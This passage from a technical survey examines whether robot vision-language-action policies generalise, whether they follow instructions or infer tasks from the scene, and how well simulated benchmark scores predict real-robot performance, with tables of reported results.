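| GemBench, Level 2 | Pressing a rose-coloured button | No |
| GemBench, Level 3 | Closing a grill after a laptop | Partly: the lid differs in size and swing |
| GemBench, Level 4 | Opening a drawer and filling it | No, but the sequence is new |
| VLABench, new categories | Picking up a kiwi | No, apart from the grip |
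| AGNOSTOS, Level 2 | A task with a USB stick | Varies, despite the label |
| MESA-Composite | Putting fish and garlic in a pan | No, but the sequence can be new |
| MESA-Category | Putting a strawberry in a bowl | No, apart from the grip |

The answer depends on how finely one divides a movement. *Decompose and Recompose* (Zhang, Wu and Han, 2026) splits the AGNOSTOS demonstrations into very short actions, such as reaching, grasping, moving and releasing, so that a language model can recombine them for new tasks. At that scale, almost anything a gripper does is a recombination, but dividing pouring into grasping, moving and tilting does not specify how fast to tilt the jug.

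A policy may also have trained on movements that are missing from the benchmark's demonstrations. RVT trains only on demonstrations of the 18 training tasks in AGNOSTOS, but π0 had already trained on recordings from many other robots. If π0 succeeds at a Level 2 task, it may have generalised, or it may have trained on something similar, and AGNOSTOS does not control for that. Similarly, MESA tests π0.5 on a strawberry, which it had never picked up in MESA-70, but its vision-language model had almost certainly trained on photographs of strawberries.

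## Do policies follow the instruction or guess the task from the scene?

A policy can perform the correct task without using its instruction. Suppose the demonstrations show a bottle and a basket only with the instruction "put the bottle in the basket", and an apple and a drawer only with "put the apple in the drawer". The policy can then identify the task from the objects alone, so behavioural cloning does not require it to use the instruction.

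Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe this with conditional entropy. $H(T \mid x)$ measures how uncertain the task $T$ remains to someone who knows $x$. In most of LIBERO's training data,

$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $s$ is what the policy observes. Either is enough to identify the task, so a policy may learn to rely on only one of them. The exception is the Goal suite, where all ten tasks start from the same scene.

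Paraphrase tests are hard to interpret. If success barely falls when "pick up the mug" becomes "grab the mug", the policy may understand both sentences or ignore both. In LIBERO-Plus, rewritten instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average over ten policies, less than any other change except new backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policy understands language well, it picks out a few keywords, or it mostly ignores the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some rewrites also replace the keywords.

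Rewording the instruction lowers performance, so policies don't completely ignore it either. The size of the drop depends on the rewording. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases change a word or two, while LIBERO-Plus may describe a plate as a flat surface for holding food. Paraphrase scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

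### Blank, meaningless and swapped instructions

To test whether policies understand the instruction or ignore it, Fei and colleagues replaced it with a blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed much the same on the Object suite, and they report a clear drop only on the Long suite. They conclude that the model behaves more like a policy that takes no language input.

The Goal suite makes this hard to accept as a general conclusion. Without an instruction, nothing there should identify which of the ten tasks to do, so a policy should succeed about 10% of the time. If success really stayed high, something else must have revealed the task, such as small differences in the objects' starting positions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports the more expected pattern from 21,350 LIBERO episodes, in which OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction on the Goal suite but ignored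 it on the Spatial suite, where the layout identifies the task.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results for π0 with every instruction replaced by a generic command such as "do something". π0 normally succeeds in about 94% of LIBERO episodes. The last column adds the paper's own method, Residual Affordance Steering.

| Suite | π0 | π0 with the added method |
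|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.2% | 79.0% |
| Object | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Goal | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Long | 30.2% | 69.4% |

Plain π0 loses more than half its success on every suite, so its instruction clearly matters, although some of the loss may occur only because an unfamiliar sentence disturbs the policy. With the added method, π0 solves almost the whole Object suite with a command that contains no information about the task, so the scene alone must be enough to identify those tasks.

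Swapping the named target avoids odd sentences. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in the scene, and changed the success check to match. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original target. A policy that succeeds without an instruction and repeats the old task when the instruction changes is probably choosing its task from the scene.

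### Does LIBERO-PRO contradict itself?

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "xxx", and the arm put the salad dressing in the basket anyway. They also write that policies cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions. These can't both be true of the same policy on the same task, because rewording an instruction doesn't affect a policy that ignores it.

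LIBERO-PRO's data support the claim that policies are indifferent to the instruction. The policies' average success rates on the suites ranged from 82% to 98% with paraphrased instructions, but were at most about 2% with a new target or action. LIBERO-PRO counts both as changes to the instruction, but the remark about rephrasing fits only the new tasks, where a small change in wording changes the task. The paper illustrates the nonsense test with only one task, from the Object suite, so it doesn't show that policies would also ignore nonsense instructions on the Goal suite.

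The near-zero scores may also be partly due to the benchmark's software. Chen, Hou and colleagues reran LIBERO-PRO after correcting how it delivers instructions to the policy. The table compares their π0.5 scores with the earlier ones, as listed in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026).

| Suite | New task, earlier | New task, corrected | Swapped positions, earlier | Swapped positions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
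| Spatial | 1% | 53.0% | 20% | 46.6% |
| Object | 1% | 11.0% | 17% | 18.2% |
| Goal | 2% | 21.2% | 38% | 34.2% |
| Long | 1% | 17.0% | 8% | 9.4% |

Swapping positions doesn't change the instruction, so a fault in delivering new instructions should have little effect on those scores. After the correction, they hardly change on three of the four suites, while the scores on new tasks rise on all four. This suggests that π0.5 responds to new requests more often than the original results implied, although every corrected score is still at least 42 points below the corresponding ordinary score. Newer policies may do better. *Video Prediction Policy 2* reports 31% to 58% on new tasks for the policy it introduces.

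### When the words select the wrong habit

Chen, Hou and colleagues labelled what π0.5 did in 381 attempts under changed instructions or scenes, because success rates don't show what a policy does instead of the requested task. In 52% of attempts, the policy carried out the original task, and in 15% it carried out another task from the demonstrations. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%, and made no coherent movement in 4%. In one example, the robot was told to put a plate on the cabinet but put the bowl there, as in its training.

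On the Goal suite, only the wording of the instruction could have caused the switches to another demonstrated task. In these attempts, π0.5 used the instruction to select a familiar movement instead of working out what the instruction meant.

They also tested this by replacing the internal state that the policy uses to guide the robot's movements. While the robot worked on one task, they swapped in a state computed from another task's instruction and starting image. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but the robot never completed the other task. The inserted state also contained visual information, so this is evidence that the state influences which task the robot attempts, but not that the words alone do.

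*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of alternative instructions for LIBERO's scenes, and attributes policy failures to shortcuts based on vision. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) instead attributes them to shortcuts based on the instruction. Both can be right, because the scene or the instruction alone is enough to identify most of LIBERO's training tasks.

### A hint in the order of the objects

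Researchers had found similar behaviour before LIBERO became the usual test. In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) trained four small models on VIMA-Bench, whose instructions mix words with pictures of objects. They expected a good policy to tolerate paraphrases and fail when the instruction was nonsense. Paraphrases did little harm to most of the models, but nonsense instructions lowered performance less than they should have.

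The table shows results for one of the stronger models, which receives each scene as a list of objects.

| Input | Level 1 (new positions) | Level 4 (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 82.7% | 48.0% |
| Random characters instead of words, pictures kept | 50.8% | 33.8% |
| Words hidden, pictures kept | 36.3% | 14.8% |
| Pictures hidden, words kept | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Whole instruction hidden | 52.4% | 33.0% |
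| Original instruction, objects listed in random order | 40.9% | 11.8% |

Hiding the whole instruction hurts performance less than shuffling the list of objects. By default, the list starts with the container, followed by the object to move and then any distractors, so a model can find the target by its position in the list without using the instruction or the images. This cue comes from how the software encodes the scene and would not exist on a real table.

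Retries also inflated the scores, because a robot that keeps trying may eventually do the right thing by accident. When Parekh and colleagues allowed no mistakes at Level 1, success with no instruction fell from 30.9% to 7.0% for another of the four models. The model in the table still succeeded 45.2% of the time, so retries explain little of its success.

### Which part of an instruction has most influence?

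A policy may use some words in an instruction and ignore others. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this for five parts of an instruction: the verb, and the object's colour, kind, size and place on the table. They first made two parts always vary together in the training data. For example, to pair colour with kind, they made every cube red, every cup blue, every car orange, and so on. "Blue" and "cup" then always referred to the same object, so the policy could learn either word and ignore the other.

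At test, they separated the pair. For example, the instruction might be to grasp the blue cube when the scene contains only a blue cup and a red cube. No object fits, but the robot's choice shows which word had more influence. If it goes for one object in $N_1$ attempts because of the colour and for the other in $N_2$ attempts because of the kind, the factor dominance rate is

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{N_1 + N_2}$$

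Suppose in 400 attempts the robot goes for the object with the right colour 236 times, for the object of the right kind 64 times, and for neither 100 times. The last 100 don't count, so the rate is $(236 - 64)/300 = 57.3\%$. π0.5 has this same rate, which means colour decided about 79% of the attempts that counted. A rate of zero would mean colour and kind had equal influence, and a negative rate would mean kind had more.

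Tests with a verb differ slightly because the robot can succeed. If training paired grasping with spheres and pulling with cars, the robot can correctly follow the instruction "grasp the car". Grasping the sphere instead counts for the verb, and pulling the car counts for the object. The formula leaves out successes, so a policy that got 390 of 400 attempts right and split its ten mistakes eight to two would have a rate of 60%, higher than π0.5's for colour and object. The rate describes only the direction of the mistakes, so readers also need the success rate to judge whether they matter.

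Qi and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models on 300 demonstrations per pair. They report a broadly consistent order of influence: colour, kind of object, place, verb, then size. In the table, a positive number means the first factor had more influence, as this order predicts.

| Pair | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, object | 57.3% | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| Colour, place | 38.6% | 8.4% | 39.5% |
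| Colour, verb | 4.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Colour, size | 54.0% | 52.4% | 33.6% |
| Object, place | −3.8% | 9.5% | 17.0% |
| Object, verb | 9.2% | 25.3% | −16.0% |
| Object, size | 22.0% | 52.4% | 1.6% |
| Place, verb | 7.4% | 12.2% | −4.5% |
| Place, size | 7.9% | 11.0% | −19.8% |
| Verb, size | 26.3% | 25.1% | 4.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT is the main exception. The verb influences it more than the kind of object does, and size influences it more than place does. The order also doesn't show how close the verb is to colour. In five of the six models, colour leads the verb by less than 7 points but leads most other factors by far more.

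Differences this small may be due to chance. If a policy had no preference and all 400 attempts counted, the standard error of the rate would be $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 5 points, so chance alone could easily produce results within about 10 points of zero. Qi and colleagues count anything above 5 points as a win when they build the ranking. When they raise the threshold to 10, the verb ties with the kind of object for π0.5, and colour, object and place all tie for GR00T-N1.7. The strong influence of colour and the weak influence of size are better supported than the order of the factors between them.

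The counts also come from a model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which used the videos to classify what the robot did. Its labels matched human labels in 88.7% of cases, but this check covered only 80 attempts, all by π0.5. An error rate of this size is unlikely to reverse a result of 57%, but it could reverse one of 4%.

### Scenes with several possible tasks

MESA tries to remove the visual shortcut from the benchmark itself. Wilcox and colleagues choose the distractors so that every scene allows several tasks from the dataset, and a policy that looks only at the scene cannot tell which one to do. If the instruction is to put an orange in a basket, the scene may also contain an apple and a bowl, so the robot could instead put the apple in the basket or the bowl, the orange in the bowl, or the bowl in the basket.

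The software also checks whether a failed attempt completed one of these other tasks. With $S$ as the success rate and $D$ as the rate of completing a wrong task, the language-following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

This score is the probability that the policy did the right task, given that it completed a task. In the orange example, a policy that chose at random among the five tasks would score about 20%. The diffusion policy, which hardly ever succeeds on MESA, scores 18.9% on the training tasks.

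π0.5 scores 87.6% on the same tasks. One can solve the formula for $D$ to estimate how the rest of its attempts ended:

| Suite | Language-following rate | Right task | Wrong task | No task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 87.6% | 62.8% | about 9% | about 28% |
| Objects in new places | 84.5% | 68.6% | about 13% | about 19% |
| New versions of objects | 76.9% | 55.4% | about 17% | about 28% |
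| New combinations of steps | 81.5% | 46.7% | about 11% | about 43% |
| New kinds of object | 44.1% | 26.4% | about 33% | about 40% |

Wilcox and colleagues conclude that good policies often understand a command but fail to carry it out. On the training tasks, π0.5 completes no task about three times as often as it completes the wrong one. But completing no task is not evidence of understanding, because the robot may have reached for and dropped either the correct object or the wrong one. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not identify failed attempts at the correct task. Recording which object the gripper touched first would help distinguish these cases.

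With new kinds of object, π0.5 completes the wrong task more often than the right one, so its problem there can't be only clumsiness.

### Why the results differ from LIBERO's

π0.5 follows instructions fairly well on MESA and often fails to on LIBERO-PRO, so the difference can't lie in the model alone. The most likely reason is the demonstrations used to train it further. Most of LIBERO's scenes give the task away, and MESA's don't.

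That can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5 completes only 21.2% of the new tasks on the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. But each instruction in that suite always goes with nearly the same movement, so a policy can memorize one movement for each of the ten instructions. In MESA, the apple may be almost anywhere and the distractors change, so the policy has to use the instruction to find the apple and the image to reach it. To make a policy combine instruction and image, the demonstrations apparently need several tasks for the same scene and several movements for the same instruction.

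The tests also differ in difficulty. MESA's 87.6% is for tasks in the demonstrations, while LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks are new. MESA's new combinations are a fairer comparison, and π0.5's language-following rate on them is still 81.5%. The two measures still differ because LIBERO-PRO counts attempts that complete nothing as failures, and the language-following rate excludes them.

### Solving the parts before the combination

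A robot that fails to follow a long instruction may have misunderstood one part or failed to combine parts it understands. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

*One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) turns this comparison into a benchmark. Its dataset contains 85 situations recorded with a real robot, each with a list of possible actions or objects. An instruction may forbid an action, exclude an object, set the number of objects or set the order. Some instructions combine two or three of the first three kinds of constraint, such as inspecting exactly two objects and leaving out a third. For every combination, the benchmark also tests each constraint separately in the same situation. The conditional score counts only combinations for which the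 model passed all of these separate tests.

In the test, four language models received text without images and chose from the list. The models had not learned from robot demonstrations and did not have to control a robot arm.

| Model | Single constraints | Combinations | Combinations after solving the parts | Same meaning, new wording | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 81.8% | 96.1% | 84.3% |
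| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 64.5% | 100% | 65.7% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.8% | 83.6% | 61.0% | 75.5% | 69.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% | 81.4% | 66.7% |

Three of the four models sometimes fail a combination even after solving each of its parts. They receive no images, so a visual shortcut can't explain these failures. All four are also better at keeping their answer when only the wording changes than at changing it when the meaning changes.

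Qwen's perfect conditional score is not very impressive because it covers few combinations. Qwen solved only 5% of the combinations of an excluded object and a forbidden action, so almost all of these must have been left out of the score because it had already failed one of the parts. GLM-5 unexpectedly scored lower on combinations whose parts it had solved than on combinations overall. This is probably because the conditional score counts a combination as solved only if the model gets all four versions of the instruction right, while the overall score counts each version separately.

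The same method could show more about MESA's fish and garlic task, which π0.5 never completes although it usually manages each half. A robot's success varies from one attempt to the next, so one success at each half would not show that it can do both reliably. Researchers would have to repeat each half many times from the same starting scene, and also test the garlic half with the fish already in the pan.

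## Does training on more varied scenes produce generalisation?

Adding variety to the demonstrations can raise a score simply because the test now falls inside the range of the training data, without making the policy any better outside that range. For example, a robot trained under fifty different lamps will probably cope with a fifty-first, but it may still fail if someone moves its camera, which stayed in the same place in every demonstration.

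### What closed the gap in Factor World

Factor World's largest gap fell from about 0.4 with 5 training environments to below 0.1 with 100. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations the same, so the fall came from more varied environments rather than more demonstrations. In the task of moving a block to a goal, they used 400 demonstrations per environment with 5 environments and 20 per environment with 100.

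However, the test values came from the same ranges as the training values. In both, for example, the camera could shift by up to 2.5 centimetres in each direction. Five camera positions spread evenly through that space would be about 3 centimetres apart, and 100 would be about 1 centimetre apart, so with more environments a test position tends to be closer to a training position. A small part of the narrowing may also come from the score in the training environments, which fell slightly as those environments became more varied.

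Their real robot was trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations, all with the head camera at the same angle. When they turned the head, success fell from 91.7% to 45.8%, the lowest rate for any single change. The backgrounds varied a lot in training, and new backgrounds made little difference.

Variety from other tasks also helped. Only 35.2% of those demonstrations came from the setting used in the tests, and many of the others showed tasks like opening a fridge. A policy trained without the others did about as well as the policy trained on the full mixture in unchanged scenes, but clearly worse in changed ones. Xie and colleagues then cut the full mixture down to the size of the smaller set. The resulting policy matched the one trained only in the test setting on most factors, although it had far fewer demonstrations of the tested skill. The main exception was new distractors, where it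 succeeded in 44.4% of trials, compared with 75.0% for the policy trained only in the test setting.

### More places or more demonstrations?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how variety in the training data affects generalisation in real rooms. The researchers collected demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, trained a separate diffusion policy for each task, and tested it on a robot arm with objects or in places that were not in its training data. Most of the experiments used two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers gave each step of an attempt up to 3 points, and the score $S$ is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

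The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

$$1 - S \approx \beta X^{-\alpha}$$

$X$ is the number of training objects, environments, or pairs of an environment and its own object, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants fitted to the results. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 in new places with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. Their score with 32 pairs was 0.933, which implies that $\alpha$ is about 0.5, so halving the gap to a perfect score takes about four times as many pairs. The square-root term in Zisselman and colleagues' bound shrinks at the same rate. However, each curve here is fitted to only six points, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

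Extra demonstrations with the same environments and objects soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or 50 per pair. Extra objects in the same environment helped only when there were few environments. With 16 environments, training with four objects in each was hardly better than training with one. Mediratta and colleagues found much the same in Procgen, where training on more levels helped but adding recordings of the same levels barely did.

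Lin and colleagues then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. In one afternoon, four people collected 50 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places. In eight new places with new objects, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90.0% of attempts at unplugging a charger.

This is good evidence that variety produces generalisation, and more convincing than Factor World's curve because the new rooms did not come from a fixed range of settings. But variety was not enough by itself. The policies started from DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained a network of the same size from scratch on varied demonstrations of pouring, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the pretrained one.

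The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the advantage of data diversity over volume the most consistent finding in this field, but adds that controlled studies are still rare. The finding may also depend on the task. Lin and colleagues expect dexterous tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per place, and *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth and precision are largely separate. On that view, a robot trained in many different scenes could still lack the precision for fine manipulation.

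### Training on LIBERO-Plus's own changes

LIBERO-Plus includes training data as well as tests. Fei and colleagues made the data by replaying LIBERO's original demonstrations in changed scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded, more than 20,000 of them. This takes little effort, but it works only when the original motion is still correct. A recorded motion reaches a bottle under red light as well as under white, but it may miss if the arm starts somewhere else or the bottle has moved. The data therefore include new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds, image noise, wording and distractors, but no new starting poses or moved targets.

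Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on this data. In *MemoryVLA++*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with their own policy, which stores past observations and predicts how the scene will develop. They trained it once on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and once on a mixture that included the LIBERO-Plus data. The table shows success rates in percent without and with the added data.

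| Factor | Varied in the added data? | OpenVLA-OFT, without | OpenVLA-OFT, with | MemoryVLA++, without | MemoryVLA++, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | 55.6 | 92.8 | 36.4 | 96.8 |
| Image noise | Yes | 78.6 | 89.3 | 63.5 | 96.0 |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7 | 94.9 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Background | Yes | 91.0 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
| Wording | Yes | 81.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| Layout | Distractors only | 68.7 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 |
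| Arm's start | No | 21.7 | 30.3 | 68.9 | 49.7 |
| All tasks | | 67.9 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 82.7 |

Tests with camera changes account for about half of the rise in OpenVLA-OFT's total score. The camera angles added to the training data differed from the test angles by 5 degrees, so the test angles were new but close to familiar ones. With new starting poses, the policy still fails in about 70% of tasks, and the small gain there may come from the 100,000 extra training steps rather than from the more varied scenes. The higher total mostly shows that the policy now tolerates changes like those in its new data, and is not evidence that it handles unfamiliar changes better.

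MemoryVLA++ gained almost ten points overall but got worse on three of the seven factors. Its success rate with new starting poses fell from 68.9% to 49.7%, possibly because the replayed runs repeat LIBERO's original motions from the original starting pose, which could strengthen the model's tendency to make those motions wherever the arm is. This doesn't explain the 17.7-point drop with reworded instructions, since the added data included rewordings. Such losses aren't inevitable, because OpenVLA-OFT improved on every factor.

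Which version of MemoryVLA++ is better depends on the use. The version with the lower total is a better fit for a robot that often starts from unusual poses. The 82.7% score also does not show that MemoryVLA++ is better than ABot-M0, which scored 80.0% without training on the changes.

### Which combinations should people demonstrate?

Demonstrating a task in every combination of scene factors quickly becomes impractical. With $N$ factors of $k$ values each, there are $k^N$ combinations but only $kN$ individual values. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations and 20 values. If a policy can combine values that it has trained on separately, the demonstrations only need to include each value at least once.

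Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to choose which combinations of conditions to demonstrate in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. Suppose a robot has to grasp, push, pull and lift cups in four colours. The table shows which of the 16 combinations of action and colour people would demonstrate under two of their designs, L and Stair, and under V, a later design by Qi and colleagues.

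| | Grasp | Push | Pull | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | L, Stair, V | L | L | L |
| Blue | L, Stair, V | Stair, V | none | none |
| Green | L, V | Stair, V | Stair, V | none |
| Yellow | L, V | none | Stair, V | Stair, V |

L covers one full row and one full column of the grid, so every demonstration involves either red or grasping. Stair alternates between changing the colour and changing the verb, and ends in the opposite corner. Both cover all eight colour and verb values with seven combinations.

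In Factor World, when two factors varied with ten values each, both designs nearly matched full coverage with 20 scene changes instead of 100. When five factors varied, only Stair was substantially better than choosing random combinations.

Gao, Xie and colleagues also tested a real arm that put a fork in a container. They varied the fork and its position, the container, and the table's height and texture. Each design used 160 demonstrations from one kitchen, and the policies also trained on BridgeData V2, an existing set of robot recordings. In two new kitchens, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts and the L policy in 24. A policy trained on 160 demonstrations of a single arrangement succeeded once. Without BridgeData V2, the Stair policy never succeeded there, so its high success rate depended on both the varied demonstrations and the older recordings.

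Some factors were harder to combine than others. In the original kitchen, the L policy succeeded on 8 of 9 new pairings of fork type and table texture, but only 2 of 9 new pairings of fork position and table height. Position and height both affect how the arm has to move, so a new pairing can require a grasp that none of the demonstrations contain. Gao, Xie and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations of more combinations of such factors.

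Varying some factors can also make a policy less robust to others. When trained without BridgeData V2, the L and Stair policies each succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts with new distractors, while the single-arrangement policy succeeded in all 15. Gao, Xie and colleagues suspect that the L and Stair designs introduced accidental correlations. When BridgeData V2 was added, both policies succeeded in all 15 attempts.

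### Does it help to target the neglected words?

V uses the factor-dominance measure, which identifies the part of an instruction that a policy tends to neglect. Qi and colleagues hold the neglected factor at one value and pair it with every value of the stronger one. Verbs usually have less influence than colours, so in the example people demonstrate grasping with every colour, as well as the combinations on the diagonal and just below it.

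Qi and colleagues tested V on a real arm with three tasks, each with a four-by-four grid of instructions. V succeeded in 54% to 67% of attempts, compared with 38% to 50% for random choice and 23% to 38% for L. On average, V was about 16 percentage points ahead of random choice and 29 ahead of L. Each rate comes from only 48 attempts, so a single lead over random choice could be due to chance, but V led in all four comparisons. On a task with coloured buns and 100 demonstrations, V also beat full coverage, which had only about six demonstrations for each instruction.

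In one simulated test, where π0.5 had to combine verbs and sizes, random choice reached 68%, while V reached 51%. Qi and colleagues suggest that size is hard to learn because it often depends on comparing objects, so extra demonstrations help less reliably. The dominance measure can identify a neglected factor, but it can't show whether more demonstrations will fix the neglect.

It is also unclear how much of V's success comes from targeting the neglected factor. In the grid above, V contains all seven Stair combinations plus two more, and Stair beat L in the earlier study. Qi and colleagues compared V with L, random choice and full coverage, but not with Stair. They could settle the question by also testing Stair and a version of V that targets the stronger factor instead.

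### Is the test scene really new?

To say that a scene is held out, one has to know what the policy trained on, which is difficult with a VLA whose pretraining included a company's private recordings. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, propose a method called RADAR, which searches the training data for the closest matches to a test and classifies the test accordingly:

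- It is in-distribution if some demonstration looks much the same and its actions would work.
- It requires visual generalisation if some demonstration's actions would work, but none of these demonstrations looks the same.
- It requires behavioural generalisation if no demonstration's actions would work.

The same test can therefore be in-distribution for one policy and require new behaviour from another. RADAR uses a VLA's internal representation of the first image and the instruction to find the demonstrations most similar to a test. A vision-language model then compares each demonstration with the test to classify it. With the strongest model that Gao, Sadigh and colleagues tried, RADAR correctly classified 92.5% of picking and placing tests, 72.8% of tests with a zipped lunch bag, and 55.2% of dress-folding tests. The mistakes mostly involved subtle differences, such as a slightly rotated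 bag.

They also applied RADAR to a private set of more than a million demonstrations and found flaws in an earlier benchmark's labels. For instance, some tests labelled as in-distribution had people in the background, and RADAR classified these as requiring visual generalisation.

RADAR can't fully solve the problem. A difference that appears only during the task, such as a tight fit when inserting a part, may not show in the first image. If the search finds no match among a million demonstrations, it may have missed one. Outsiders also can't search a dataset that a company keeps private.

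Comparing policies with the same pretraining is still informative. In the fork experiment, the Stair policy and the single-arrangement policy had both trained on BridgeData V2. Even if that dataset contains kitchens like the two in the test, that alone can't explain why one policy succeeded 31 times and the other once.

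## Do benchmark scores predict behaviour on real robots?

The owner of a domestic robot might use simulated scores to predict how often a policy will succeed in her home, which of several policies will do best there, or which changes, such as a new tablecloth or a moved camera, will cause the most failures.

A simulator can rank policies correctly but overestimate how often they succeed. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated attempts, and in 40%, 30% and 20% of real ones. The ranking is the same, but each simulated success rate is twice the real one. These rates also don't show whether the policies fail for the same reasons in simulation and on real robots.

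Most studies report a correlation. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely pairs of simulated and real scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's $\rho$ measures how well two rankings agree. Both are 1 in this example, so a high correlation alone is not evidence that the simulated success rates match the real ones.

### Do simulators rank policies correctly?

Wilcox and colleagues compared MESA scores with ratings from RoboArena, a network of real robots on which people compare two policies without knowing which is which. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess.

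| Method | MESA success rate | RoboArena rating |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 52.0% | 1983 |
| π0-FAST | 35.3% | 1932 |
| π0 | 31.7% | 984 |
| PG-FM | 22.8% | 1797 |
| PG-Bin | 0.9% | 835 |

The rankings differ only in the order of π0 and PG-FM. With $d$ as the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ as the number of methods,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

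Only five of the 120 possible rankings of five methods agree with RoboArena's at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence that MESA's ranking is better than random, but five methods are too few to tell how much better.

The one disagreement is also large. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 813 points means that people would prefer PG-FM to π0 in about 99% of comparisons, but $\rho$ is based only on rankings, where this is the smallest possible error. Pearson's $r$, which accounts for the size of the gaps, is only 0.71. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that PG-FM did better on RoboArena because the version tested there had trained on far more real-robot data. If so, the two evaluations tested differently trained versions of the same designs. MESA's evidence that pretraining on robot data helps also comes from comparing π0 with PG-FM, and the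 RoboArena results do not confirm it.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports closer agreement for picking up objects, with $r = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.98$ against results from 752 RoboArena picking tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things are positive but less certain, because there were fewer real attempts.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) replaces the usual physics software with a learned world model. Scores in this model correlated strongly with scores on real robots for four kinds of policy on four tasks, including routing a rope and sweeping up a pile. The comparison included versions saved partway through training, which makes a high correlation easier to get because it is easier to tell a half-trained policy from a finished one than to choose between two good ones.

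The ranking of policies on LIBERO did not hold on a very different robot. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four policies on a real two-armed robot, with 50 attempts per task and setting. The tasks were wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts.

| Policy | Familiar conditions | New positions | New objects and positions |
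|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT beats π0 on ordinary LIBERO, 97.1% to 94.2%, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it succeeded less than a fifth as often as π0. Its arm usually reached roughly the right place but narrowly missed the grasp, sometimes by less than a centimetre. This is not an entirely fair test of LIBERO, which has different tasks and only one arm. Zhang and colleagues also trained π0 separately for each task, but trained OpenVLA-OFT on all of them at once.

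The real-robot results for new positions also conflict with those of Colosseum V2. On its simulated two-arm tasks, the pretrained π0.5 lost a slightly larger share of its success than ACT did when objects were in new positions. On the real robot, ACT lost 63% of its success and π0 lost 8%. The models and tasks differ, but these results are a reason not to conclude from the simulation alone that pretraining doesn't help when objects are moved.

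### Do simulators predict the success rate?

*GSWorld* (2025) tested two policies, both trained only on real recordings, in a photorealistic simulator and on the real robot.

| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |

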